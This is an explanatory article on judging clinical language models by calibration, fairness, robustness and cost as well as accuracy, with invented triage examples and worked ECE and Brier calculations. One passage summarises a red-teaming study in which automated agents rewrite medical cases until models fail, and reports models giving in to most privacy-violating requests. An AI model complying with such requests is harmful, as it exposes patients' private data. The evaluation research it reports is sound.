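# Choosing a language model architecture for healthcare by calibration, fairness, toxicity, robustness and cost

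## Language model architectures and the clinical tasks they are compared on

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what might follow it, or to a set of labels. Hospitals use such models, or are considering them, to sort patient messages, estimate a patient's risk of death, extract drug names from notes and draft replies. Several models can usually do the same job, but they differ in architecture (the network's structural design), size, training data and later tuning. A buyer tests a checkpoint, which is a particular trained model with fixed weights (the numbers set during training).

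Rankings of checkpoints usually use headline accuracy, the share of benchmark questions a model gets right. Five other properties matter in a clinic. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Subgroup fairness is how equal a chosen measure of performance or treatment is across groups of patients. Toxicity is abusive, hateful or demeaning content in text, usually scored by a separate classifier. Robustness is how well performance holds up when the wording, the patients or the hospital changes. Inference cost is the money, time, memory and energy a trained model needs for each case.

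### From text to probabilities

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*), and specialised terms tend to break into several. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers. Most current models are transformers, whose layers use an operation called attention to update each token's vector with a weighted mix of other tokens' vectors. As a result, "cold" ends up with different vectors in "cold sweats" and "I have a cold".

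At the end the network computes a score for every possible output. The score is called a logit and can be any real number. A function called softmax turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Dividing every logit by a temperature of 0.5 first raises the top probability to 0.59 but leaves the order of the words unchanged. A model's probabilities can therefore change a good deal while its preferred answer stays the same, so calibration and accuracy need separate tests.

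The outputs can be labels instead of words. Take a message about chest tightness and suppose the logits are 2.0 for "urgent" and 0.5 for "routine": softmax gives 0.82 and 0.18. A model that generates text has to spread its probability over the whole vocabulary, so it might give 0.30 to "urgent", 0.10 to "routine" and the remaining 0.60 to tokens such as "This" that would begin a sentence. One can still compare the two words that matter, or rescale them to 0.75 and 0.25. (All of these numbers are invented.)

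Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, applied pairwise ranking to patients' messages. They gave a model two messages, asked whether the second should come before the first, and recorded the probability of the token "YES". Then they swapped the messages and asked again. The difference between the two probabilities determined which patient came first. Asking in both orders reduced the effect of which message the model saw first.

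### Fine-tuning and prompting

Developers first pretrain almost every model to predict missing or upcoming tokens in very large amounts of text. They can then adapt it to a clinical task in two main ways.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled examples of the task, which changes its weights. A developer may freeze the pretrained network and train only a new output layer, or update every weight. Updating every weight takes a lot of computing power when a model has billions of them, so Peng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction*, used a less demanding method called LoRA for their larger models. LoRA inserts small trainable matrices into the attention layers and leaves the original weights unchanged.

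Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user writes an instruction, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model generates a continuation. Jurafsky and Martin note that only the context and the network's activations differ from one prompt to the next. A hospital can therefore try prompting in an afternoon without a training set, but it will still need labelled cases to evaluate the results.

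### The families a buyer may compare

Encoder-only models compute a vector for each input token from the tokens on both sides of it, and are not normally used to write text. The best-known example is BERT, from 2018. Its developers hid some tokens in ordinary text and trained the network to fill them in. For classification, a developer adds a small output layer called a classification head. It multiplies the vector of a special token at the start of the text by learned weights to get one logit per label, then applies softmax. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that this usually requires a few thousand labelled examples.

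Encoders tend to be small. Jurafsky and Martin note that the original BERT has about 100 million parameters, whereas the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. The real hospital messages that Gatto and colleagues collected averaged 511 tokens, so a large share would not fit. Newer encoders accept much longer inputs, up to 8,192 tokens for ModernBERT.

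Decoder-only models, such as GPT, Claude and Llama, generate text one token at a time. The model uses only the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Because its output is text, a decoder is far more flexible than an encoder with a head, and one checkpoint can sort a message, summarise it and draft the answer. A third transformer design, the encoder-decoder, combines an encoder with a decoder and is common in translation.

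Choosing an encoder or a decoder doesn't determine whether to fine-tune or prompt it, though people often pair encoders with fine-tuning and decoders with prompting. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) describes decoders with a light classification head for clinical notes. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) leaves a decoder frozen and trains a separate head on its internal vectors. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) covers encoders with a head, encoders tuned on fill-in-the-blank prompts, and Llama models both prompted and fine-tuned. Its encoders have around 340 million parameters and its Llama 3.3 has 70 billion, so even a careful study can end up comparing model sizes as well as designs.

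Mixture-of-experts models are usually decoders in which some layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called "experts". A small router selects a few experts for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters might use only 10 billion per token, which saves computation, but all 100 billion must normally still be kept in memory. Training determines which tokens the router sends to each expert, and the experts need not correspond to medical specialties or any other subjects a clinician would recognise.

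State-space models replace attention, or most of it, with a running summary of fixed size. The point is cost. In a transformer the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, and the memory for past tokens grows in proportion to it. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, gives the figures for Mamba, the best-known state-space family, as time proportional to length and constant memory during generation. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update in the previous version, Mamba-2, as

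hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + γₜBₜxₜ

Here hₜ is the summary after token t, xₜ is the new input, and αₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly older content fades. The factors γₜ and Bₜ control how much of the new token enters the summary and where. The model computes αₜ, γₜ and Bₜ from the current token, so it can keep some information and discard the rest.

A fixed-size summary must lose some information. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) treats poorer retrieval from very long, unstructured text as an unavoidable result of this compression. In clinical use, a model might miss an allergy mentioned once in ten years of notes, but this is a guess based on the design and needs testing. Earlier versions also failed at simple tracking tasks, such as telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and Lahoti and colleagues redesigned the update partly to fix this. Many developers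 now combine the two kinds of layer in hybrid models. The saving is probably minor for a portal message of a few hundred tokens but could be large for a whole patient record.

Reasoning models are normally decoders, although many shortlists present them as a separate architecture. They have extra training on problems with a checkable answer, such as mathematics, and they generate a long stretch of intermediate text before the final answer. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists encoders, decoders and encoder-decoders as the main types and treats reasoning as a way of automating the generation process. A model trained to reason can also be used without generating the intermediate text. In *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a reasoning checkpoint, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen, to produce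 the class label as its next token.

Post-training adjusts a model's weights after pretraining to make it follow instructions, match human preferences or reason. Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory and can slightly change the outputs. Both produce a different checkpoint with the same architecture, so test results for one version may not carry over to another.

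Access to the model's weights also matters. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, fine-tune it and record every logit. With a proprietary model, the hospital is limited to what the vendor's interface returns, which may not include probabilities.

### Fixed answers and free text

Some clinical tasks have a fixed set of answers. Ravichandran and colleagues used three: predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of 21,139 intensive care admissions, predicting failure of a transplanted kidney within 360 days, and assigning an urgency level to patients in more than 18,000 ambulance records. An encoder with a classification head and several fine-tuned decoders chose from the same labels, so the researchers could score them in the same way. *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* (2026) also compares encoders and decoders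 on a fixed set of answers, using true-or-false questions. It uses the first generated token as the decoder's answer and the classification as the encoder's.

Other tasks end in free text, such as a discharge summary or a reply to a worried parent. Many replies could be good, and a reply can be partly right. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways of grading such output. Scores based on word overlap with a reference text correlate only weakly with factual accuracy. Clinicians can grade against a written rubric, but their agreement with each other also needs checking. A second language model can grade at scale, but it tends to favour answers based on their position or length.

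Whether a model outputs labels or free text determines which of the five properties researchers can measure directly. Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, so it needs outcomes that are clearly right or wrong. The usual robustness tests count answers that change from right to wrong, and many fairness measures compare error rates between groups. To apply these measures to free text, someone must first turn the output into yes-or-no judgements, such as whether the patient's notes support each claim in a summary. Toxicity classifiers score written text, so they can't be used on an encoder that only outputs "urgent" or "routine". Inference cost can be measured for both kinds of output, though free text usually costs more because the model must generate every token.

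### An invented example: sorting 1,000 messages

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 patient messages, of which 100 are urgent and 900 routine. It is considering three models, and both the clinic and the models are invented:

- A is an encoder that a developer has fine-tuned on labelled messages. It outputs a probability for each of the two labels.
- B is a general-purpose decoder that the clinic prompts to reply "urgent" or "routine".
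- C is a reasoning decoder, which generates intermediate text before it gives one of the same two labels.

A differs from B in architecture, adaptation method and very likely size. If A is better calibrated, the clinic cannot tell from that result alone which difference is responsible.

The example's rate of one urgent message in ten is realistic. In *Students Need More Attention*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2020) had healthcare providers label 1,756 messages from a university hospital's portal, and 170 were urgent, just under 10%. They explain that patients with an urgent problem tend to phone instead. Real messages are also private, so some researchers use artificial ones. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) compares fine-tuned heads with prompting on messages generated by a small language model. Gatto and colleagues point out that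 the definition of "urgent" varies between clinicians and between organisations, whereas the example assumes that everyone agrees on it. A clinic should therefore have its own staff label at least some of the test messages.

Three measures describe the errors of any such sorter. Suppose a sorter other than A, B or C flags 170 of the 1,000 messages as urgent, and 80 of those 170 are urgent. Sensitivity is the share of urgent messages that the sorter flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The 20 it misses are cases of undertriage, in which a model judges a patient less urgent than they are. The false positive rate is the share of routine messages that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. These 90 are cases of overtriage, the opposite error. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged messages that are urgent, here 80 of 170, or about 47%.

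When a model outputs a probability, the clinic chooses the threshold above which a message counts as urgent. Lowering the threshold can catch more urgent messages but usually causes more false alarms, so a sensitivity figure is of little use without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

Predictive value depends on how common urgent messages are, even if the sorter's sensitivity stays at 80% and its false positive rate at 10%. In a clinic where only 20 messages in 1,000 are urgent, the same sorter flags 16 urgent messages and 98 routine ones, so its positive predictive value drops from 47% to 14%.

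## Why accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a clinical model

Most studies of language models in medicine measure accuracy, and few measure much else. In *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Of these, 95.4% measured accuracy, 15.8% measured fairness, bias or toxicity (counted together), 4.6% measured aspects of deployment such as cost and speed, and 1.2%, or about six studies, measured calibration. An earlier version of the review, *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, also gives a figure for robustness, 14.8%. Only 5% of the studies used real patient data. The reviewers worked mainly from titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some studies that measured calibration but did not mention it there.

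Newer reviews found much the same. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same categories to 187 studies, of which 94.1% measured accuracy and 2.7% calibration. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Takahashi, 2026) sorted 247 studies into different categories, so the shares aren't directly comparable. Accuracy was again the most common, at 57.9%, while 6.9% of the studies covered robustness, two covered privacy and none covered security. Another review, *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, found inconsistent reporting of calibration, fairness and results for demographic subgroups.

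People rarely spell out the case for choosing a model by headline accuracy. It seems to need four premises:

1. The test resembles the work the model will do.
2. Every error costs the same.
3. The average describes every patient.
4. A more accurate model is also better in other ways, such as robustness and fairness.

If all four were true, a clinic could simply take the most accurate model it could afford.

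### "The test resembles the work"

Bedi and colleagues found that 44.5% of the studies they reviewed tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions. They repeat another group's comparison of this practice to certifying a car for the road based on a multiple-choice test.

Real patient data seem to have become more common since then. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies up to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Only 19 were prospective randomised trials. Reviews of single specialties found similar shares using real patient data, with 24% in ophthalmology (Zhang and colleagues) and 32% in infectious diseases (*Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*). Only four of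 the 187 ophthalmology studies tested a model in a working clinic.

An unrealistic test may rank models in a different order than the real work would. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) ran a set of models on MedQA, which has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and on HealthBench, which has open-ended health questions and grading rubrics written by physicians. The order changed considerably. GPT-4o was among the top models on MedQA but dropped well down on HealthBench, while MedGemma, a medical model, moved up. A small change to MedQA's instructions lowered the median score only from 86% to 80%, but three models, including MedGemma, lost more than 35%.

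The tests also leave out the people who use the models. *IatroBench* (2026) cites an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which models working alone identified medical conditions with 94.9% accuracy, but people using them did no better than a control group. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues ran a randomised study with 101 US generalist physicians. Access to a chatbot improved their management plans, but they often left out good recommendations it had given them, and they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. Bedi and colleagues mention a study of software that drafted replies to patients' messages. Clinicians used only 20% of the drafts and saved no time, although their burnout scores improved.

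A clinic can deal with part of this problem by testing on its own messages, labelled by its own staff, but it would still need to find out whether nurses act on the flags. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, start from the same gap, noting that models now routinely beat humans on licensing exams but that much less is known about how this carries over to practice.

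### "Every error costs the same"

Accuracy counts a missed emergency and a false alarm as one error each. In the hypothetical clinic, 100 of the 1,000 messages are urgent. The table compares the errors of the three candidates with those of two rules that ignore the messages. All the figures are invented.

| Sorter | Urgent messages missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if one miss equals ten false alarms |
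|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fine-tuned encoder) | 20 | 60 | 92% | 260 |
| B (prompted decoder) | 45 | 25 | 93% | 475 |
| C (reasoning decoder) | 35 | 25 | 94% | 375 |
| Call everything routine | 100 | 0 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Call everything urgent | 0 | 900 | 10% | 900 |

C is the most accurate candidate. A is the least accurate, only two points better than calling everything routine. But A catches 80 of the urgent messages, against 65 for C and 55 for B. To take this into account, let r be the number of false alarms that the clinic considers as bad as one missed urgent message. Then

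cost = r × (urgent messages missed) + (false alarms)

With r = 10, A costs 10 × 20 + 60 = 260, which makes the least accurate candidate the best.

Ranking by accuracy amounts to setting r = 1. A beats C whenever 20r + 60 is less than 35r + 25, which means r is more than 7/3, or about 2.3. To choose between them, the clinic only has to decide whether missing an urgent message is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and doesn't have to agree on exactly ten. B is worse than C at any positive r because it raises the same number of false alarms and misses more urgent messages. Accuracy can have little to do with total harm. If a missed urgent message is ten times as bad as a false alarm, then of the two rules at the bottom of the table, the one with 10% accuracy does less harm than the one with 90%.

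Setting r is a clinical judgement. Gatto and colleagues point out that clinicians eventually get to every message, perhaps within two or three business days, so a missed urgent message usually means a delay, which could be harmless for a mild infection but fatal for a heart attack. Their scale has six levels, from "emergency attention needed" to "no medical attention needed", and a clinic could give each kind of mistake on such a scale its own weight. The formula also assumes that the sixtieth false alarm does as much harm as the first, which may be wrong if nurses start to ignore the flags. About 57% of A's flags are right (80 of 140), compared with 72% of C's (65 of 90). The totals apply only to the models as currently set up. If C can output a usable probability, a lower threshold might let it overtake A.

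An accuracy score counts all errors equally, but some clinical errors can do more harm than others. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2024) mentions a study in which a model answered patients' messages. Some of the answers contained safety errors, and one could have killed the patient.

Wu and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure how severe a model's errors are. They based 100 cases on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take. Three physicians rated the harm that could follow from taking or omitting each action, and a harm counted as severe only if all three agreed. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the model failed to recommend something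 the patient needed.

These rates probably overstate the harm to real patients. They are based on someone following the advice as if it were complete, and the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the model had implied it without stating it. But the high share of omissions is still a problem for anyone relying on exam scores, because a multiple-choice question lists the possible actions and so doesn't test whether the model would suggest them unprompted.

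### "The average describes every patient"

A model's overall error rate only loosely limits its error rate for a small group. Suppose a model (not one of the clinic's three) sorts 940 of 1,000 messages correctly, and 100 of the messages come from patients writing in a second language. The model could have sorted only 60 of those 100 correctly, along with 880 of the other 900. Its overall accuracy would be 94%, but its accuracy would be 60% for the second-language messages and almost 98% for the rest.

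If a group makes up a share s of the test, its error rate can be as high as the overall error rate divided by s, up to 100%. Here the overall error rate is 6%, so the limit is 60% for a group that makes up 10% of the test and 12% for a group that makes up half. High overall accuracy therefore limits the error rate much less for small groups than for large ones.

Averaging over different kinds of cases causes a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues pooled 28 evaluations of diagnosis from 17 ophthalmology studies and found an average accuracy of 59.4%. The results varied widely, and I², which estimates how much of the variation is due to real differences rather than chance, was 94.5%. GPT-3.5 scored higher in the pooled results than its successor, GPT-4, probably because the studies used different cases. A hospital choosing a model for glaucoma patients can't learn much from such an average.

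A buyer who wants figures for separate patient groups will often not find any. Only 15.8% of the studies that Bedi and colleagues reviewed looked at fairness, bias or toxicity. Small samples are another obstacle. Chen and colleagues found that at least a quarter of studies had samples smaller than 30. In a sample that small, one answer changes the overall score by more than three percentage points, and splitting the cases by patient group would be pointless.

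### "A more accurate model is better in other ways too"

HELM, a general framework for evaluating language models, found that accuracy tends to rise together with robustness and fairness. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), a small medical study, suggests the same. It tested six models on 150 MedQA questions and added a patient's race and sex to each question to see whether the answer changed. It also asked each model to make a small, plausible change to the case that would make a specific different answer correct, and counted each success as a valid counterfactual. An automated judge flagged explanations that seemed to rely on stereotypes.

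| Model | Accuracy | Answer change rate | Valid counterfactuals | Stereotype flags per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 16.0% | 63.3% | 3.68 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 31.3% | 25.3% | 3.98 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 30.7% | 24.7% | 3.55 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 48.7% | 10.7% | 5.09 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 59.3% | 18.0% | 2.75 |

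The more accurate models mostly changed their answers less, as expected. If the added details are irrelevant, both versions of a question have the same correct answer, so whenever a model's answer changes, at least one of its two answers must be wrong. The share of answers that change therefore can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. For example, a model that is 94% accurate on both versions can change at most 12% of its answers.

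The other two columns fit the premise less well. MedGemma is far ahead on counterfactuals, but the DeepSeek model comes last despite ranking third on accuracy. Stereotype flags show no clear relation to accuracy, and OpenBioLLM, the least accurate model, has the second-fewest flags.

The study has weaknesses that affect all these findings. No clinician checked the automated judgements, and GPT-4o mini, one of the models under test, made most of them. The researchers attached a fixed age of 45 to some questions, so one case described a 45-year-old man and a 25-year-old woman in the same sentence. They also ran the medical models at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed by chance.

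The argument about error rates also has a gap, because it needs the model's accuracy on both versions of the question and headline accuracy covers only the original. Pan and colleagues looked for versions on which accuracy drops sharply. They used dynamic red-teaming, in which automated agents repeatedly modify a test case to try to make the model fail. They tested 16 models for robustness and 15 across all four of their areas: robustness, privacy, bias and hallucination (making up facts or sources). For robustness, they took 100 MedQA questions that each model had answered correctly and gave the agents up to five rounds per question. The median failure rate was 94%, and the most resilient model, o4-mini, failed on 69%. They then ran a similar test on the six best models with 192 HealthBench cases, and failure rates were above 70%.

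The results in the other areas were also poor:

- **Privacy.** The models gave in to 86% of 81 requests that would break privacy law, with no adversarial rewriting at all. An explicit instruction to obey the law reduced this to 67%.
- **Bias.** Changing the patient's identity, for example their ethnicity or income, led to a biased recommendation in 24% of 415 scenarios. Cues that encourage common errors of reasoning did so in 81%.
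- **Hallucination.** Every model made factual errors in more than half of 131 cases, which the researchers had chosen because earlier models failed on them.

None of these is an everyday error rate. The agents could see the model's earlier replies and try again. If each round had an independent 43% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five rounds would be 94%. The tests can also be unrealistic, a general concern that *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* raises about robustness studies. Many of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Wu and colleagues used a gentler method, probably closer to normal use, in which physicians chose changes to each case that should not have affected the right advice. Every model they tested still did worse on the changed cases.

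Accuracy was still relevant under red-teaming. The two models that lasted longest on MedQA, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were also among the four most accurate after the change in instructions. But DeepSeek-R1 failed every privacy scenario once the agents modified them. On HealthBench, o3 had the best initial score, 42%, but was no more robust than the other five.

There is little reason to expect some properties to be linked to accuracy. Two models with identical accuracy can differ greatly in calibration, as the effect of temperature shows, and inference cost may even rise with accuracy if the most accurate candidate is a reasoning model like C.

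Accuracy is still a sensible way to reject weak candidates. Few clinics would need a second measure to rule out a model that scores 55% when others score above 80%. But shortlisted models tend to have similar accuracy, and the correlation is much less useful for choosing among them. In the results of Purkayastha and colleagues, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini are within 3.5 points of one another in accuracy and have nearly identical answer change rates, but their rates of valid counterfactuals range from 10% to 25% and their stereotype flags from 1.81 to 3.98 per question. The invented clinic's candidates are even closer in accuracy, within two points, and on 1,000 messages part of that gap could be chance.

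## Calibration and what expected calibration error measures

A clinic can turn a probability into a decision once it has decided how much worse a missed urgent message is than a false alarm. If one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, flagging a message is worthwhile when its chance of being urgent is above 1/11, or about 9%. In general the threshold is 1/(1 + r), where r is the number of false alarms that equal one miss. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to ovarian tumours. Choosing advanced surgery at a 10% chance of cancer means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

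The rule only works if about 9% of the messages that the model rates at 9% turn out to be urgent. If messages rated at 5% turn out to be urgent 15% of the time, the clinic will miss many that it would have wanted flagged. The probability can matter even when the top answer stays the same. Sharma, Patel and colleagues note in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2026) that a 91% probability of cancer calls for a different action than a 54% probability.

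### Computing expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Here Ŷ is the model's answer, Y is the right answer and P̂ is the model's confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

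A finite test can't check this exactly, because it may contain only one answer with a confidence of 0.8137. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. Zero is the best possible score.

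Suppose each of the invented clinic's candidates uses only two levels of confidence. (How to get such numbers out of B and C, which generate text, is a separate problem.)

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fine-tuned encoder) | 0.95 | 800 | 96% | 0.01 |
| | 0.75 | 200 | 76% | 0.01 |
| B (prompted decoder) | 0.98 | 900 | 95% | 0.03 |
| | 0.85 | 100 | 75% | 0.10 |
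| C (reasoning decoder) | 0.99 | 900 | 96% | 0.03 |
| | 0.90 | 100 | 76% | 0.14 |

- A: 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.010
- B: 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.037
- C: 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.041

Ranking the candidates by ECE reverses their order by accuracy. A is slightly underconfident, while B and C are overconfident, especially in their lower-confidence predictions.

A buyer will usually have to calculate expected calibration error themselves. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration scores in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

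### How ECE can mislead

A useless model can have an ECE of zero. Suppose 900 of 1,000 messages are routine and the rest are urgent, and a model labels every message routine with 90% confidence. Its ECE is zero because its accuracy is also 90%, but it misses every urgent message.

ECE also pools the "urgent" answers with the "routine" ones. Only 57% of A's "urgent" answers are right, but its confidence is never below 75%, so it is overconfident by at least 18 points on those answers. It is underconfident by at least 4 points when it answers "routine". Both kinds of answer fall into the same bins, so the errors offset each other. ECE can therefore be 0.010 even when confidence is badly misleading on the messages the clinic cares about most. B and C have the same problem. B's "urgent" answers are right 69% of the time at confidences of at least 85%, and C's are right 72% of the time at confidences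 of at least 90%.

Real models show similar differences between classes. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) studies models that predict clinical conditions and reports a much larger calibration error for positive cases than for negative ones, whatever the number of bins. If the cases are split by true outcome, part of such a gap is unavoidable, because the observed rate among patients who have a condition is always 100%. Splitting by the model's answer, as above, avoids this. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) reports an ECE of 0.007 for a recalibrated image classifier, but an error of 0.021 when it is computed separately for each class.

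Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel inside a bin. Suppose the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds 100 answers at 0.91, of which 99 are right, and 100 answers at 0.99, of which 91 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the gap is zero, although each group is off by 8 points. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that for any choice of bins there is a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. It also describes a recalibrated image classifier whose calibration error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

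The choice of bins affects ECE more when a model states only a few confidence values, because a small change in a bin boundary can move a large block of answers from one bin to another. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 mostly stated confidences such as 90, 95 and 100 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and that its ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins.

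Using very many bins isn't a solution, because small bins inflate ECE. Take a perfectly calibrated model that is right 80% of the time. In a bin of 20 answers it will rarely get exactly 16 right, and ECE counts every deviation as an error, whichever direction it goes in. With n answers in a bin and a true accuracy of p, the average gap due to chance is about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model's answers are correct with probability 0.8, the accuracy measured in a bin will differ from 0.8 by about 0.07 on average with 20 answers per bin, and by 0.007 with 2,000. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 200 cases and 15 bins, in which expected calibration error was consistently well above its true value of zero. The paper found that this upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated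 models, so small test sets tend to understate the advantage of a well-calibrated model.

The invented clinic's test of 1,000 messages is large enough to distinguish A from B and C, but not B from C, whose ECEs differ by only 0.004. A perfectly calibrated model with A's levels of confidence would show an ECE of about 0.010 by chance, so there is no evidence that A is miscalibrated overall. The ECEs of B and C are well above what chance would produce.

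Several alternatives reduce these problems. Adaptive calibration error (ACE), introduced by Nixon and colleagues, uses bins that each hold the same number of predictions and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy over bins and classes. It suits models that give most answers a confidence near 1, because most equal-width bins would then be almost empty. Roelofs and colleagues also found bins with equal counts less biased. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses no bins. It trains a second model to correct the first one's probabilities and measures how much the correction helps on new cases. On average this gives a lower bound on the true error, whereas ordinary ECE tends to overestimate it.

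A single number also can't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, or at which predicted probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a calibration plot (also called a reliability diagram), which shows the observed rate at each predicted probability, with confidence intervals.

### Discrimination, the Brier score and log-likelihood

Calibration concerns the numerical level of a model's scores, while discrimination is how well the scores separate positive cases from negative ones, whatever their level. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

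What AUROC measures depends on which cases count as positive. In studies of risk models, the positive cases are usually patients with the disease. In studies of confidence, they are the model's correct answers, so AUROC measures whether the model tends to be more confident when it is right. The AUROC figures for A, B and C below are the second kind.

A model can discriminate well and still be miscalibrated. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. They note that dividing every probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, but would put even women at extremely high risk below the threshold for advanced surgery.

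Two other measures reward calibration and discrimination together. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 or 0:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Negative log-likelihood is the average of −log(probability of the correct label), and lower is better. It is strictly proper, which means that on average only the true probabilities give the best possible score. A model that always states the base rate therefore scores worse on average than one that states the true probability for each case, if those probabilities vary.

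The Brier score and log-likelihood differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 75% confidence adds 0.56 to the Brier sum and 1.39 to the log-likelihood sum. At 99% confidence, it adds 0.98 and 4.61. The Brier penalty for a single answer can never exceed 1, whereas the log-likelihood penalty has no upper limit.

These are the scores for the invented clinic:

| Sorter | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood | AUROC (right or wrong) |
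|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 0.010 | 0.067 | 0.246 | 0.72 |
| B | 93% | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.253 | 0.64 |
| C | 94% | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.238 | 0.66 |
| Call everything routine, at 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.50 |

C has the worst ECE of the three models but the best Brier score, because its greater accuracy outweighs its poorer calibration. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part (the squared gaps) and a part that depends on how often the model is right at each level of confidence. The two parts are 0.003 and 0.053 for C, and 0.0001 and 0.067 for A. C also has the best log-likelihood, but A ranks ahead of B on this measure because B makes more of its mistakes at very high confidence.

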